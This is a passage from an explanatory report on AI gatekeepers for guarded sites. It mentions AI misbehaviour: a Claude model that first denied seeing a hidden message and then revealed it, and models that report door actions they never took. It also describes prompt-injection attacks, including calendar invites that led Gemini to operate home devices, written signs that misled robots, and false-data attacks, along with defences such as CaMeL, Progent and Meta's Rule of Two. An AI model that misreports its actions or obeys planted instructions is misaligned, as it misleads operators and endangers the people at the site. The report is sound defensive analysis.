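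The extra training helped honest users less. Qwen3.6-35B scored about 80 per cent on Tensor Trust's legitimate requests both before and after it. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, improved from 33 to 72 per cent on those requests, but attacks against it also succeeded more often, up from 40 to 58 per cent. It had seemed fairly secure before the training partly because it refused so many requests.

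Anyone has been able to download these attacks since 2023, and some may be in the newer models' training data. Zheng and colleagues did not test automated attacks that adapt to the model, so 7 per cent probably understates how often a determined attacker at a gate would succeed.

### Instructions that don't stay secret

The best-known recent disclosures involve the system prompts of Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and within hours a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said was its system prompt, more than 270,000 characters long. Some reports said Fable had been hacked, but the security company Penligent points out that no public evidence shows a breach of Anthropic's infrastructure or customer data.

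The same thing happened with Fable 5.2 in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that Pliny published 953,659 characters of instructions and tool descriptions a little over two hours after the launch. Anthropic had released a version of about 32,000 characters. The model reportedly ignored forged orders to drop its safeguards. But when Pliny hid a message in its input, it first denied having seen the message and then revealed it.

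Pliny took the November prompt from Claude Code, a program that people run on their own computers, which gives them more ways to extract the prompt than a visitor has through an intercom. The leaks are therefore better evidence of how long a widely used prompt stays secret than of how easily a gatekeeper would reveal one in conversation. Sites still have good reason to assume that an attacker will eventually read their gatekeeper's instructions. An attacker could do little harm with a description of the visitor process, but a lot with a door code or a list of the checks that staff skip at shift change.

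### Attack rates in 2026

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, their reports on model testing. The most useful figures show how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports such figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports later ones from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

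| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
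| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6's results varied enormously with the setting. An agent that uses a computer through its screen has to interpret whatever appears there, including pictures and text from strangers. A gatekeeper that watches a camera and talks freely with visitors is probably closer to that situation than to a restricted coding environment, although none of these tests involved gatekeeping.

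If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rise from 17.8 to 78.6 per cent would have taken eight tries instead of 200. Attempts evidently succeeded quickly in some situations and failed all 200 times in others. A site that tests each approach once would therefore learn little about which of its situations are weak.

In the coding results, Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because Anthropic made the test harder. The rate falls by about four-fifths from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, a more informative comparison because both figures appear in the same card. But if 0.41 per cent is the chance of success for each attempt, and attempts are independent, 200 attempts would still have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success.

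Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting injection. These comparisons are good news for buyers, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed at a particular site's gate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and the same warning applies to injection tests.

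A model's resistance also depends on how it receives the attacker's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions straight into the chat, and failed more often when the instructions came through tools and outside content. A model guarding a gate may therefore be easier to manipulate through the paperwork it reads than through conversation. An attacker can also combine injection with an ordinary lie, which more than doubled the success rate against GPT-6 in the SEA benchmark.

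### What happens when many people try

A developer's own testers may miss attacks that a crowd would find. Gray Swan ran a public indirect injection contest, which it designed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes that test AI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up the results, with co-authors from all of these organisations. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model.

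Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. An intruder at a guarded door would want the same concealment, because an entry that looks routine doesn't raise an alarm.

The contest shows what is possible rather than what usually happens, because the attackers had time, prizes to win and thousands of failures to learn from. Few visitors to a freight yard would go to such lengths, but an intelligence service that wanted to enter a classified site might go further.

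Attacks that adapt to a model's refusals work far better than fixed ones. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading models on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break the safety rules it learned in training. Fixed templates, such as encoded messages and standard role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the successful attacks came from a second model that rewrote its message after each refusal, and most of these took no more than two revisions.

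Jailbreaks and injections differ, but the pattern probably carries over, because in both cases the attacker can learn from a refusal. Limiting conversation length helps against an attacker who wears the gatekeeper down slowly, but it would help much less against one who succeeds on the second or third try.

### Signs, invitations and sound

A gatekeeper with a camera can read any text in view, including text on a visitor's badge, clipboard or van. Models that combine vision and language can give such text too much weight. In a 2021 demonstration, an OpenAI vision model identified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it.

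Later research went beyond mislabelled fruit and tested models that control machines. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) used written signs to mislead the models that steered simulated cars and drones, and then a small robotic vehicle in the real world. The signs made the machines take actions their operators had not asked for, such as driving on when they should have stopped. These machines followed a route or a target and did not decide who could enter a building, but the experiments show that an attacker can use printed words to change what a physical system does without access to its software.

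A visitor who uses a sign to instruct the model also has to keep human guards from noticing the instruction, unless nobody is watching the gate. A guard would probably notice a placard with an order on it, but small print on an ordinary-looking delivery note would attract less attention.

Attackers anywhere in the world can use calendar invitations to send instructions to a model that reads the calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent invitations containing planted instructions to a user of Gemini, Google's assistant. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and, during the conversation that followed, switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler in a real flat. The researchers reported the problem to Google, which added safeguards before they published the paper.

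This demonstration comes closest to the gatekeeper's case, because a planted message led a language model to operate devices in a building. Gemini already had permission to control the devices, so the researchers did not have to hack them. A gatekeeper that checks an employee's calendar for expected visitors would also read text written by strangers, and it would control the lock. The study is evidence that such an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would work now, because the researchers set up the flat and chose the attacks, and Google has since changed the product.

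Sound creates a similar problem. When software turns speech into text for the model, the text may not show whether the visitor, her companion or a nearby phone was speaking. A site can use a directional microphone or separate the speakers, but the visitor's own words would still reach the model.

### What training and filters can do

Training has reduced attack rates the most, and better training on the instruction hierarchy will probably reduce them further. Researchers have also tried to build the hierarchy more deeply into the model. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work that marks the system prompt by giving it a different numerical representation from the user's text inside the model, so a visitor can't imitate the marking by typing it. The model still has to learn to rank the marked text above the visitor's.

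A filter is a separate program that checks the model's input for attacks or its output for secrets. A simple filter could search each answer for the door code, but it would miss a code that the model had translated or turned into a riddle. In one case from Tensor Trust, the code was "Croatia" and the model described it as the losing finalist of the 2018 World Cup.

Language models are better at spotting such hints. When Toyer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 230 answers, it caught 84 per cent of the leaks, and 97 per cent of its warnings were right. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught only 13 per cent. Newer models would presumably do better than both. But a filter built on a language model also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so she can try to fool it too. If the filter is a copy of the gatekeeper's model, the same trick may work on both.

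Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that sophisticated attacks on ChatGPT got through about half the time before OpenAI applied further countermeasures. OpenAI now compares such attacks to social engineering, because the best of them resemble a plausible request more than a crude command to ignore the rules, which makes them harder to filter. A message that claims to come from the facilities office and asks the gatekeeper to admit a technician early might be an attack or a genuine request. The wording may not show which it is, but a call to the office would.

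### Whether injection will ever go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way that programmers can remove SQL injection, because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. As long as a model interprets both together, some input may always lead it to follow data as if it were an instruction.

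Developers can reply that attack success rates keep falling. The best model in the 2023 access-code test granted access in 16 per cent of selected attacks, and by June 2026 Anthropic measured a success rate of less than 0.5 per cent in its coding test. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the improvement is real. A model that sometimes fails can still be useful as a guard, and human guards make mistakes too.

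Both positions can be right, because one is about how often attacks succeed and the other is about whether anyone can rule them out. A low success rate is enough for a lobby directory, but it is less reassuring at a classified door, where an attacker looks for the rare input that works. Even the 0.41 per cent measured in a test of coding agents is 41 times the limit that intelligence facilities set for automatic doors in ordinary use, and the rate at a gate may well be higher.

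OpenAI's guidance from March 2026 is close to the Centre's view. As Penligent summarises it, developers should design agents so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage, instead of relying on the model to recognise every malicious input. A site can start by keeping secrets such as the door code from the gatekeeper, since no injection can make a model reveal a code it has never received. Conventional software can compare what a visitor types with the stored code.

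## From the model's answer to the lock

A language model produces only text, so other software has to operate the lock. To open a door, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and its details, such as "unlock" and "door 4". Ordinary software reads the message and passes the command to the physical access control system, which releases the lock. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model generates its next step. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes this loop for office agents, but it could control a door just as easily.

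The door controller receives only a command, not the conversation behind it. If it recognises the system that sent the command, it releases the lock, whether the model found a matching work order or accepted a lie. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns of the same gap in business software, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Any check on the model's decision therefore has to happen between the tool call and the controller.

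The site's operators also need to know what the lock actually did. Models sometimes report actions they have not taken, so a sensor on the door is a better source than the model's account.

### What a deceived model could change

The harm depends on which commands the software will accept from the model.

| Power | What an impostor could gain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | One entry | Seconds, though she may stay inside for hours |
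| Issue a badge | A working card | Until the card expires or someone cancels it |
| Edit the access list | Entry at every door the list covers | Until someone notices the change |
| Silence alarms | Time to force a door or prop one open | Until someone restores the alarm |

Once an impostor has a badge or is on the access list, she doesn't need to deceive the model again, and her entries will look routine in the log.

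The PACS Modernization Working Group's *Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2020) already limits what human operators of access control software can do in US federal buildings. Under this guidance, operators should not be able to open doors remotely beyond their own security assignment or give other users more privileges than their own authorisation allows. The system should log every override and every time an operator uses the software to let in someone without a card. A site that treated the model as another operator would have to give it a security assignment, which should be low because the model talks to strangers all day.

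Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In Muruaga's example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can send the documents to an outsider. At a gate, the equivalent might be a model allowed to silence a "door held open" alarm and unlock the loading bay. Software outside the model can record what the model has done and block the second action.

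### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so it had permission to write files in its own directory, where Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

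The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to keep them apart. His solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a token instead of a file name, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

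A gatekeeper is in the compiler's position, because a visitor who cannot open the door herself can try to get the gatekeeper to open it for her. David C, who wrote the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that prompt injection may never be fully removed, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his view, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Before connecting a gatekeeper to a lock, a site's managers could consider whether they would put an unlock button on the outside of the gate.

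David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. A stranger at a gate may ring the bell, ask questions and wait, so a model talking to her at the gate could call a guard but not open the door.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks but treats excessive agency, which means giving a model unsafe autonomy, as a separate risk. The distinction is useful to a site's operators, who can decide how much power the model has even though they can't make it impossible to trick.

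### One unlisted visitor, three designs

Suppose the contractor who arrives at nine in the evening to repair the cooling unit is an impostor. She is not on the visitor list, but she says the facilities supervisor approved her visit that afternoon, and the gatekeeper accepts everything she says. Muruaga tests defences in much the same way, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so that the result does not depend on whether the model would have resisted.

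| | Model decides | Model proposes, policy engine decides | Model informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sends | An unlock command | A request with her name, the door and the time | A summary of her story and the records it found |
| What happens next | The controller obeys | The engine looks for a work order, a valid card and the host's approval | A guard reads the records and calls the supervisor |
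| Usual result | She gets in | The engine refuses her or calls a guard | The guard refuses her |
| Worst outcome | She gets in, and the log shows an approved entry | She gets in because the engine relied on facts the model supplied | She gets in because the guard relied on the summary |

When the model alone decides whether to open the lock, no other check can stop a visitor who lies to it successfully. If the model can also edit the access list, at worst she can come back whenever she likes.

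A policy engine helps only if its facts come from a source other than the model. If the model fills in the "host has approved" field on a request, the engine will correctly apply its rule to a false statement. The approval has to come from the host's own phone or computer. The model might also identify the impostor as a different technician who is on the list. The engine would then find that name and open the door, unless it also required that technician's card and PIN at the reader.

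When a person makes the decision, the model's summary can mislead them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found this problem in coding agents that ask for approval before they act. The attack had given the agent false information about its own earlier checks, so the reasons it showed the user made a malicious change look safe. A guard therefore needs to see the original work order and call the supervisor personally.

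A site can combine the last two designs. The policy engine can handle people on the list, whose cards and work orders it can check. It has no basis for admitting an unlisted visitor, so it should pass the case to a guard.

### A model trained to decide

*LLMAC*, the February 2026 paper on access control, proposes the first design, in which a language model makes the decision. Its evidence comes from a homework system with seven written rules, such as that only the author may submit a piece of work and that nobody may grade it before it has two reviews. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial requests, labelled each by applying the rules, and used a tenth of the data to train Mistral 7B, a small open model.

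| Method | What it bases decisions on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMAC | Examples of the seven rules | 98.5% |
| Attribute-based control | Details such as role, time and place | 58.5% |
| Discretionary control | Permissions granted by the owner | 27.5% |
| Role-based control | The user's role | 14.5% |

The comparison is unfair to conventional software. The correct answers came from applying the written rules, so a policy engine with all seven rules would score 100 per cent by definition. The versions tested evidently lacked some of the rules, since none got any grading request right.

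The model's own score is also less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule that allows every upload and refuses everything else could produce all the published scores, including those for each type of request. It would do so in a test of 200 requests made up of 26 uploads, 38 attempts to replace homework (three of them permitted) and 136 other requests that should all be refused. This breakdown is inferred from the scores, but it fits them exactly. In the paper's seven sample decisions, the model allows the upload and refuses the other six requests. The model may have learned more than the simple rule, but the scores don't show that it did.

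The researchers did not test the model against attackers, and they leave prompt injection to future work. Each request was a structured record of a user, an action and a piece of homework, with the relevant facts already established. A gatekeeper has to work out the facts while dealing with someone who may be lying, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the model would do in that role.

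The paper's better argument is that the model explains its decisions in ordinary language, which could help auditors. But one sample refusal gives two possible reasons, that the homework was already submitted or that the user was not the author, without identifying which applied. A policy engine can record which condition failed, and a language model could turn that record into a readable sentence without making the decision.

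### Defences outside the model

Several research groups have built defences meant to work even when the model is fooled. Many of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents handle email, payments and travel bookings while attackers plant text in what the agents read.

The simplest defence is least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Progent applies this to AI agents by checking each tool call against a policy that sets which tools the agent may use and how. A policy for a gatekeeper might allow the agent to look up a work order and call a guard, and block everything else.

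CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also separates trusted from untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material. It has no tools and can only return specific information, such as a name.
3. Conventional software runs the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
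4. Before every tool call, the software checks those labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

For a gatekeeper, the site would supply the trusted request, which might be to collect the visitor's name and job number, find the work order, ask the host, and open the door only if the host agrees. An instruction hidden in a delivery note could not add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the note. It could still make the second model return a false job number. The policy therefore has to require that approval come from the host and not from anything the visitor supplied.

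*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a monitor holds back any action that its policy cannot settle and the agent carries on as if the action had gone through. A second language model or a person then decides, often with more evidence than was available at first. At a gate, this would work well for badges and changes to the access list, since a new badge can stay inactive until a supervisor confirms it. It would not work for the lock, because the visitor cannot go on to the plant room while the decision is pending.

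The table shows how well these defences worked in AgentDojo and how much they reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The first row comes from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Choi and colleagues tested false data, in which the attacker makes planted text look like part of a trusted record instead of giving orders.

| Defence | Source | Attack | Attack success, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
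|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | Planted orders | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| KAIROS | Hempel and colleagues | Planted orders | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| Progent | Choi and colleagues | False data | 49.1% and 22.2% | 86.5% and 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Choi and colleagues | False data | 49.1% and 0% | 86.5% and 36.5% |

The false-data results are the most worrying for a gate. The agent in that test ran on GPT-5.2, which followed planted instructions only 0.2 per cent of the time even without extra defences, but nearly half of the attacks using false data succeeded. A line in a visitor form that looks like the host's approval would be such an attack. Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks. The normal version let 23.1 per cent through, largely because a bug removed the labels from information that the second model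 had extracted. Sites therefore need to test conventional safeguards too.

CaMeL's protection can make an agent less useful. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports a much higher completion rate for CaMeL, 77 per cent, so the loss evidently depends on the setup. KAIROS also completed far fewer ordinary tasks, only 42.7 per cent, when it refused every doubtful action instead of holding it.

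Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones in most of these tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve its planted text against each defence. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate reached 7.7 per cent against Progent and 28.0 per cent against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack.

Ma and colleagues also found that agents are most vulnerable when the user leaves the choice of action open. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini agent succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when users made open-ended requests, such as asking it to work through a to-do list on a web page. They succeeded 63.9 and 43.3 per cent of the time for the two groups of more precise requests. So it is probably riskier to tell a gatekeeper to deal with whoever turns up than to have it collect five details and send them to a guard.

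Limits on permissions also do not ensure that a permitted action is the right one. A gatekeeper with permission to open door 4 for visitors could still open it for the wrong visitor. Muruaga's system checks each action against the agent's declared task and its earlier actions. It cut data theft in AgentDojo from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero, but manipulation, another class of attack in his tests, was still at 12.1 per cent, down from 90.5. The share of tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

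None of these agents controlled a lock, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how an agent would perform at a guarded door. The loss of usefulness might be smaller at a gate, because a gatekeeper should rarely act on what strangers write, as office agents often have to. If a strict policy blocks a request at a staffed gate, the visitor waits for a guard.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check a design before anyone builds it. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

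- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

A gatekeeper always has the first property, because it talks to strangers. If it also controls the lock, it has the other two, since an access control system is sensitive and unlocking a door changes something. The rule therefore excludes a design in which the model decides alone. A policy engine could count as the reliable check if it gets its facts from a source other than the model.

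Even a gatekeeper with no control over the lock still has all three of the rule's properties if it can read the whole visitor list and talk to visitors, because talking to a visitor is communication with the outside world. An impostor could get it to read out names. A safer lookup would take a job number and return only whether it matches a job that evening, with a limit on wrong guesses.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is a design aid, and Meta gives no measured attack rate for it.

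### Short permissions and a separate access list

A mistaken permission does less harm if it expires quickly. The policy engine could issue a permission for one person to open one door once within the next five minutes. Like Hardy's capability, the permission would itself identify the door, so it would not work if an impostor persuaded the gatekeeper to try the records room instead. The federal guidance likewise calls for sites to disable accounts that have expired or gone unused for a set period, and to revoke access within a set time.

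Software can also check that the steps happen in the right order. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a program that examines every path through a plan before the plan starts. In one of their examples, the program rejects a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. Another rule requires any open incident ticket to be closed eventually. A site could use the same method to require that the host approve any unlock command beforehand and that every temporary badge eventually be cancelled.

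The access list needs the strictest control, because the policy engine bases its answers on it. If an impostor can trick the gatekeeper into adding a name to the list, the engine will admit the impostor even when it is working correctly. The federal guidance says that the system should accept changes to its records only from a trusted source, and it lists separation of duties among the applicable controls. The gatekeeper can draft an entry, but someone in the security office should approve it under their own login.

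Software outside the model has to enforce that approval. An instruction such as "always ask before changing the list" is only more text for the model to read, and Muruaga points out that a model can ignore it or an attacker can override it.

### What a gatekeeper without authority can still do

If the card reader admits people on the list and a guard decides about everyone else, the model may seem to add little. But much of a guard's work is conversation, and without any power to open the door, a gatekeeper could still:

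- greet visitors, answer questions and give directions in their own language
- explain why a card failed and what to do next
- collect a visitor's name, company, host and reason for coming
- check a job number and point out details that don't match
- find the host's number in the site's directory and place the call
- prepare a summary for the guard, with the original records attached
- draft a visitor badge or a log entry for someone to approve
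- call a guard or raise an alarm.

Letting the model call a guard gives it real power, but is safer than letting it unlock a door. An impostor gains little by persuading the model to call a guard, although repeated false alarms cause problems of their own. A site can therefore let the model tighten access but not relax any rule.

The objection is stronger about money. Suppose 400 people arrive at a gate each day and 20 of them are not on the list. If the gatekeeper's preparation cuts each of those cases from ten minutes to five, it saves a guard 100 minutes a day. One guard might then cover several gates remotely, but the site would still have to pay someone to take the calls. The saving is smaller at a classified room with an automatic door, where the rules already require a cleared person inside during working hours.

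## False alarms, wrongful refusals and outages

Most people who reach a guarded door have a right to go through it, so most of a gatekeeper's mistakes will affect honest people. If a contractor comes to repair a cooling unit and the system mistakes her for an intruder, refuses her entry or stops working, the unit stays broken even though nobody has attacked the site.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

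Suppose a million people pass through a site's gates and ten of them are intruders. The gatekeeper raises an alarm for 99 per cent of the intruders and 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 intruders and about 10,000 honest people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

A guard who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly an intruder. The answer depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share of entrants who are intruders. If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of intruders that the system flags and *f* is the share of honest people that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

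*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Flagging fewer honest people changes the result a great deal, as the table shows for a gate with 2,000 entries a day, while catching every intruder instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change it.

| Honest people flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 a day | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 a day | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 5 days | About 1 in 11 |
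| 0.001% | 1 every 50 days | About 1 in 2 |

At that gate, a real intruder would turn up about once every 50 days. The intruder rate of ten in a million is an assumption, and few sites know their actual rate. If intruders are rarer, an even smaller share of alarms will be real.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, about one in 11 of the alarms that pass both checks would be real. Looking up a work order could be such a check, but a second copy of the same model would be a poor one because it would tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes.

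False alarms also change how people treat real ones. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations* (Lindberg and Christiansson, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, cites research on hospital nurses, who responded to about 90 per cent of alarms if they thought the system was 90 per cent reliable. If guards behave the same way, they will soon respond to very few alarms from a system whose alarms are nearly always false.

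### The clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a student's clarinet was mistaken for a rifle. The school's cameras feed a ZeroEyes system that scans video for weapons using an image detector, not a language model. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that the boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held the instrument like a shouldered rifle. An officer searched classrooms until dispatchers reported that the suspected rifle was probably a band instrument.

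ZeroEyes employees review each alert before it goes to the police, so this one had already passed a second check. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a reviewer who has only seconds to judge a possible gun will tend to call it a gun. If he is right, the reviewer's mistakes are not independent of the software's, and the second check removes fewer false alarms than one would calculate by assuming they were.

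Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not. His argument has some force. Suppose a missed gunman does *L* units of harm, a needless lockdown does *C*, and an alert has probability *p* of being real. Sending the police is then worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, it is worthwhile even when only about one alert in 1,000 is real.

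But this calculation holds only if the police and the school respond to the thousandth alert as well as they did to the first, and if a false alert is fairly harmless. Armed officers who expect a gunman could hurt someone. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but without the number of false alerts over the same period, we can't tell how often an alert is real.

Detectors also miss weapons. A student who killed a classmate at a Nashville high school in January 2025 was too far from the cameras for a different company's system to detect his gun.

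A guarded site can keep *C* low by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. If the gatekeeper flags the contractor's story, a guard can ask to see her work order, which delays her by a few minutes. Locking down the whole site should require stronger evidence than a language model's flag.

### Sending guards to alarms

Lindberg and Christiansson used a simulation of central Gothenburg to test whether a language model could choose which guard to send when an alarm went off. The simulated guards patrolled real streets and carried different keys. A guard needed the right keys to resolve an alarm, but could check the outside of the building without them.

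The researchers set up OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in three ways. One setup received only written instructions, another also received worked examples, and the third received records of similar past alarms. A conventional program with fixed rules did the same job for comparison. In the main test, each method handled three scenarios twice, with 100 alarms and 30 guards each time. The alarms came in clusters, as they often do in practice.

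| Method | Average time until a guard arrived | 95% of alarms reached within | Commands the simulator rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.3 minutes | 23.2 minutes | 2.3% |
| Model with instructions only | 15.7 minutes | 46.2 minutes | 18.9% |
| Model with worked examples | 13.3 minutes | 37.2 minutes | 1.8% |
| Model with similar past alarms | 13.8 minutes | 34.2 minutes | 14.4% |

All four methods eventually dealt with every alarm, but the fixed rules were fastest and cost almost nothing to run. The simulator rejected commands that made no sense, such as sending a guard who was already busy. In one scenario, it rejected more than a quarter of the commands from the model given only instructions, and 5 per cent of that model's alarms waited more than 81 minutes.

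When Lindberg and Christiansson doubled the number of alarms to 200, the version with worked examples was the only method that left some unresolved. It had seemed the most reliable because the simulator rejected so few of its commands, but it kept sending the same guard to a new alarm before he reached the previous one. Each command was valid, so the rejection rate did not reveal the problem. Neither did eight small tests of individual rules, which all four methods passed. At 300 alarms, every method left some unresolved. The model with past alarms resolved 292 and the fixed rules 289, though a bug in the rules probably explains some of their failures.

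The researchers used a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to answer guards' questions, such as where to find a building's alarm panel. Its answers scored about 0.82 out of 1 when the software gave it only the relevant building's description, compared with 0.69 for fixed rules. When the software gave it every building's description, the score fell to about 0.66 and the average wait rose from 0.4 seconds to more than eight. Another language model scored the answers by comparing them with answers that a language model had written, so the scores may favour answers phrased like a model's.

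Lindberg and Christiansson wanted to reduce alarm fatigue, but their simulation contained no false alarms and no human operators, so it can't show whether any of their methods would do so. They also used invented data, one model for each task and no significance tests. The difference between 1.8 and 18.9 per cent of commands rejected is probably real, but the one between 1.8 and 2.3 per cent means little. Newer models might perform much closer to the fixed rules. For now, the thesis supports using conventional software to send the guards and a language model to answer their questions.

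### A call for help that went to the wrong place

An alarm can also fail because it never reaches anyone who can act. In 2019 a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, California, where a security robot made by Knightscope was on patrol. The robot had an emergency button and the word "POLICE" on its body. Cogo Guebara pressed the button repeatedly, but the robot only told her to step out of the way and continued on its route. Her companion dialled 911, and about 15 minutes later an injured woman left in an ambulance.

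NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that pressing the button on the park's robot placed a call to Knightscope rather than the police. The city's police chief said the department was still working out its procedures, so it had not advertised the feature. The park had no sign explaining what the robot could do.

This robot followed a set route and played fixed phrases without using a language model, so the case isn't evidence of how a model would understand a cry for help. The fault was in the button's connection, and a language-model gatekeeper could have the same fault if its "call a guard" command went to a vendor's help desk or an unstaffed phone. A site can test for this by triggering the alarm at three in the morning and timing how long a guard takes to arrive.

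This kind of failure may be more dangerous when the machine can talk. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC News that people's expectations of a robot change dramatically as soon as it speaks. Someone who has just had a fluent conversation with a gatekeeper will probably believe it when it says help is coming, and may wait beside it instead of calling someone.

### What one refusal in a thousand means

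The rules for intelligence facilities allow an automatic door to refuse one authorised person in 1,000. At that rate, a gate with 2,000 entries a day would refuse an average of two people a day, or 730 a year if it is equally busy every day. If refusals are independent, at least one will happen on 86 per cent of days. A guard who needs ten minutes to sort out each case would spend an average of 20 minutes a day on them, while at a site with no guard the people refused would be left outside.

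Language models can refuse honest people far more often than that. In the SEA benchmark's Chinese tasks, GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt refused 55 per cent of honest requests. If 100 of the 2,000 people were unlisted visitors and the gatekeeper refused them at the same rate, 55 would need a guard every day. The rate at a gate could be quite different, since the benchmark's requests involved money and private data.

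A gate can also meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 on average while repeatedly refusing the same few people. If both of the day's refusals always fell among the same ten employees, who each arrive once a day, each of them would be turned away about one day in five, and everyone else would get in every time.

### Speech that the system mishears

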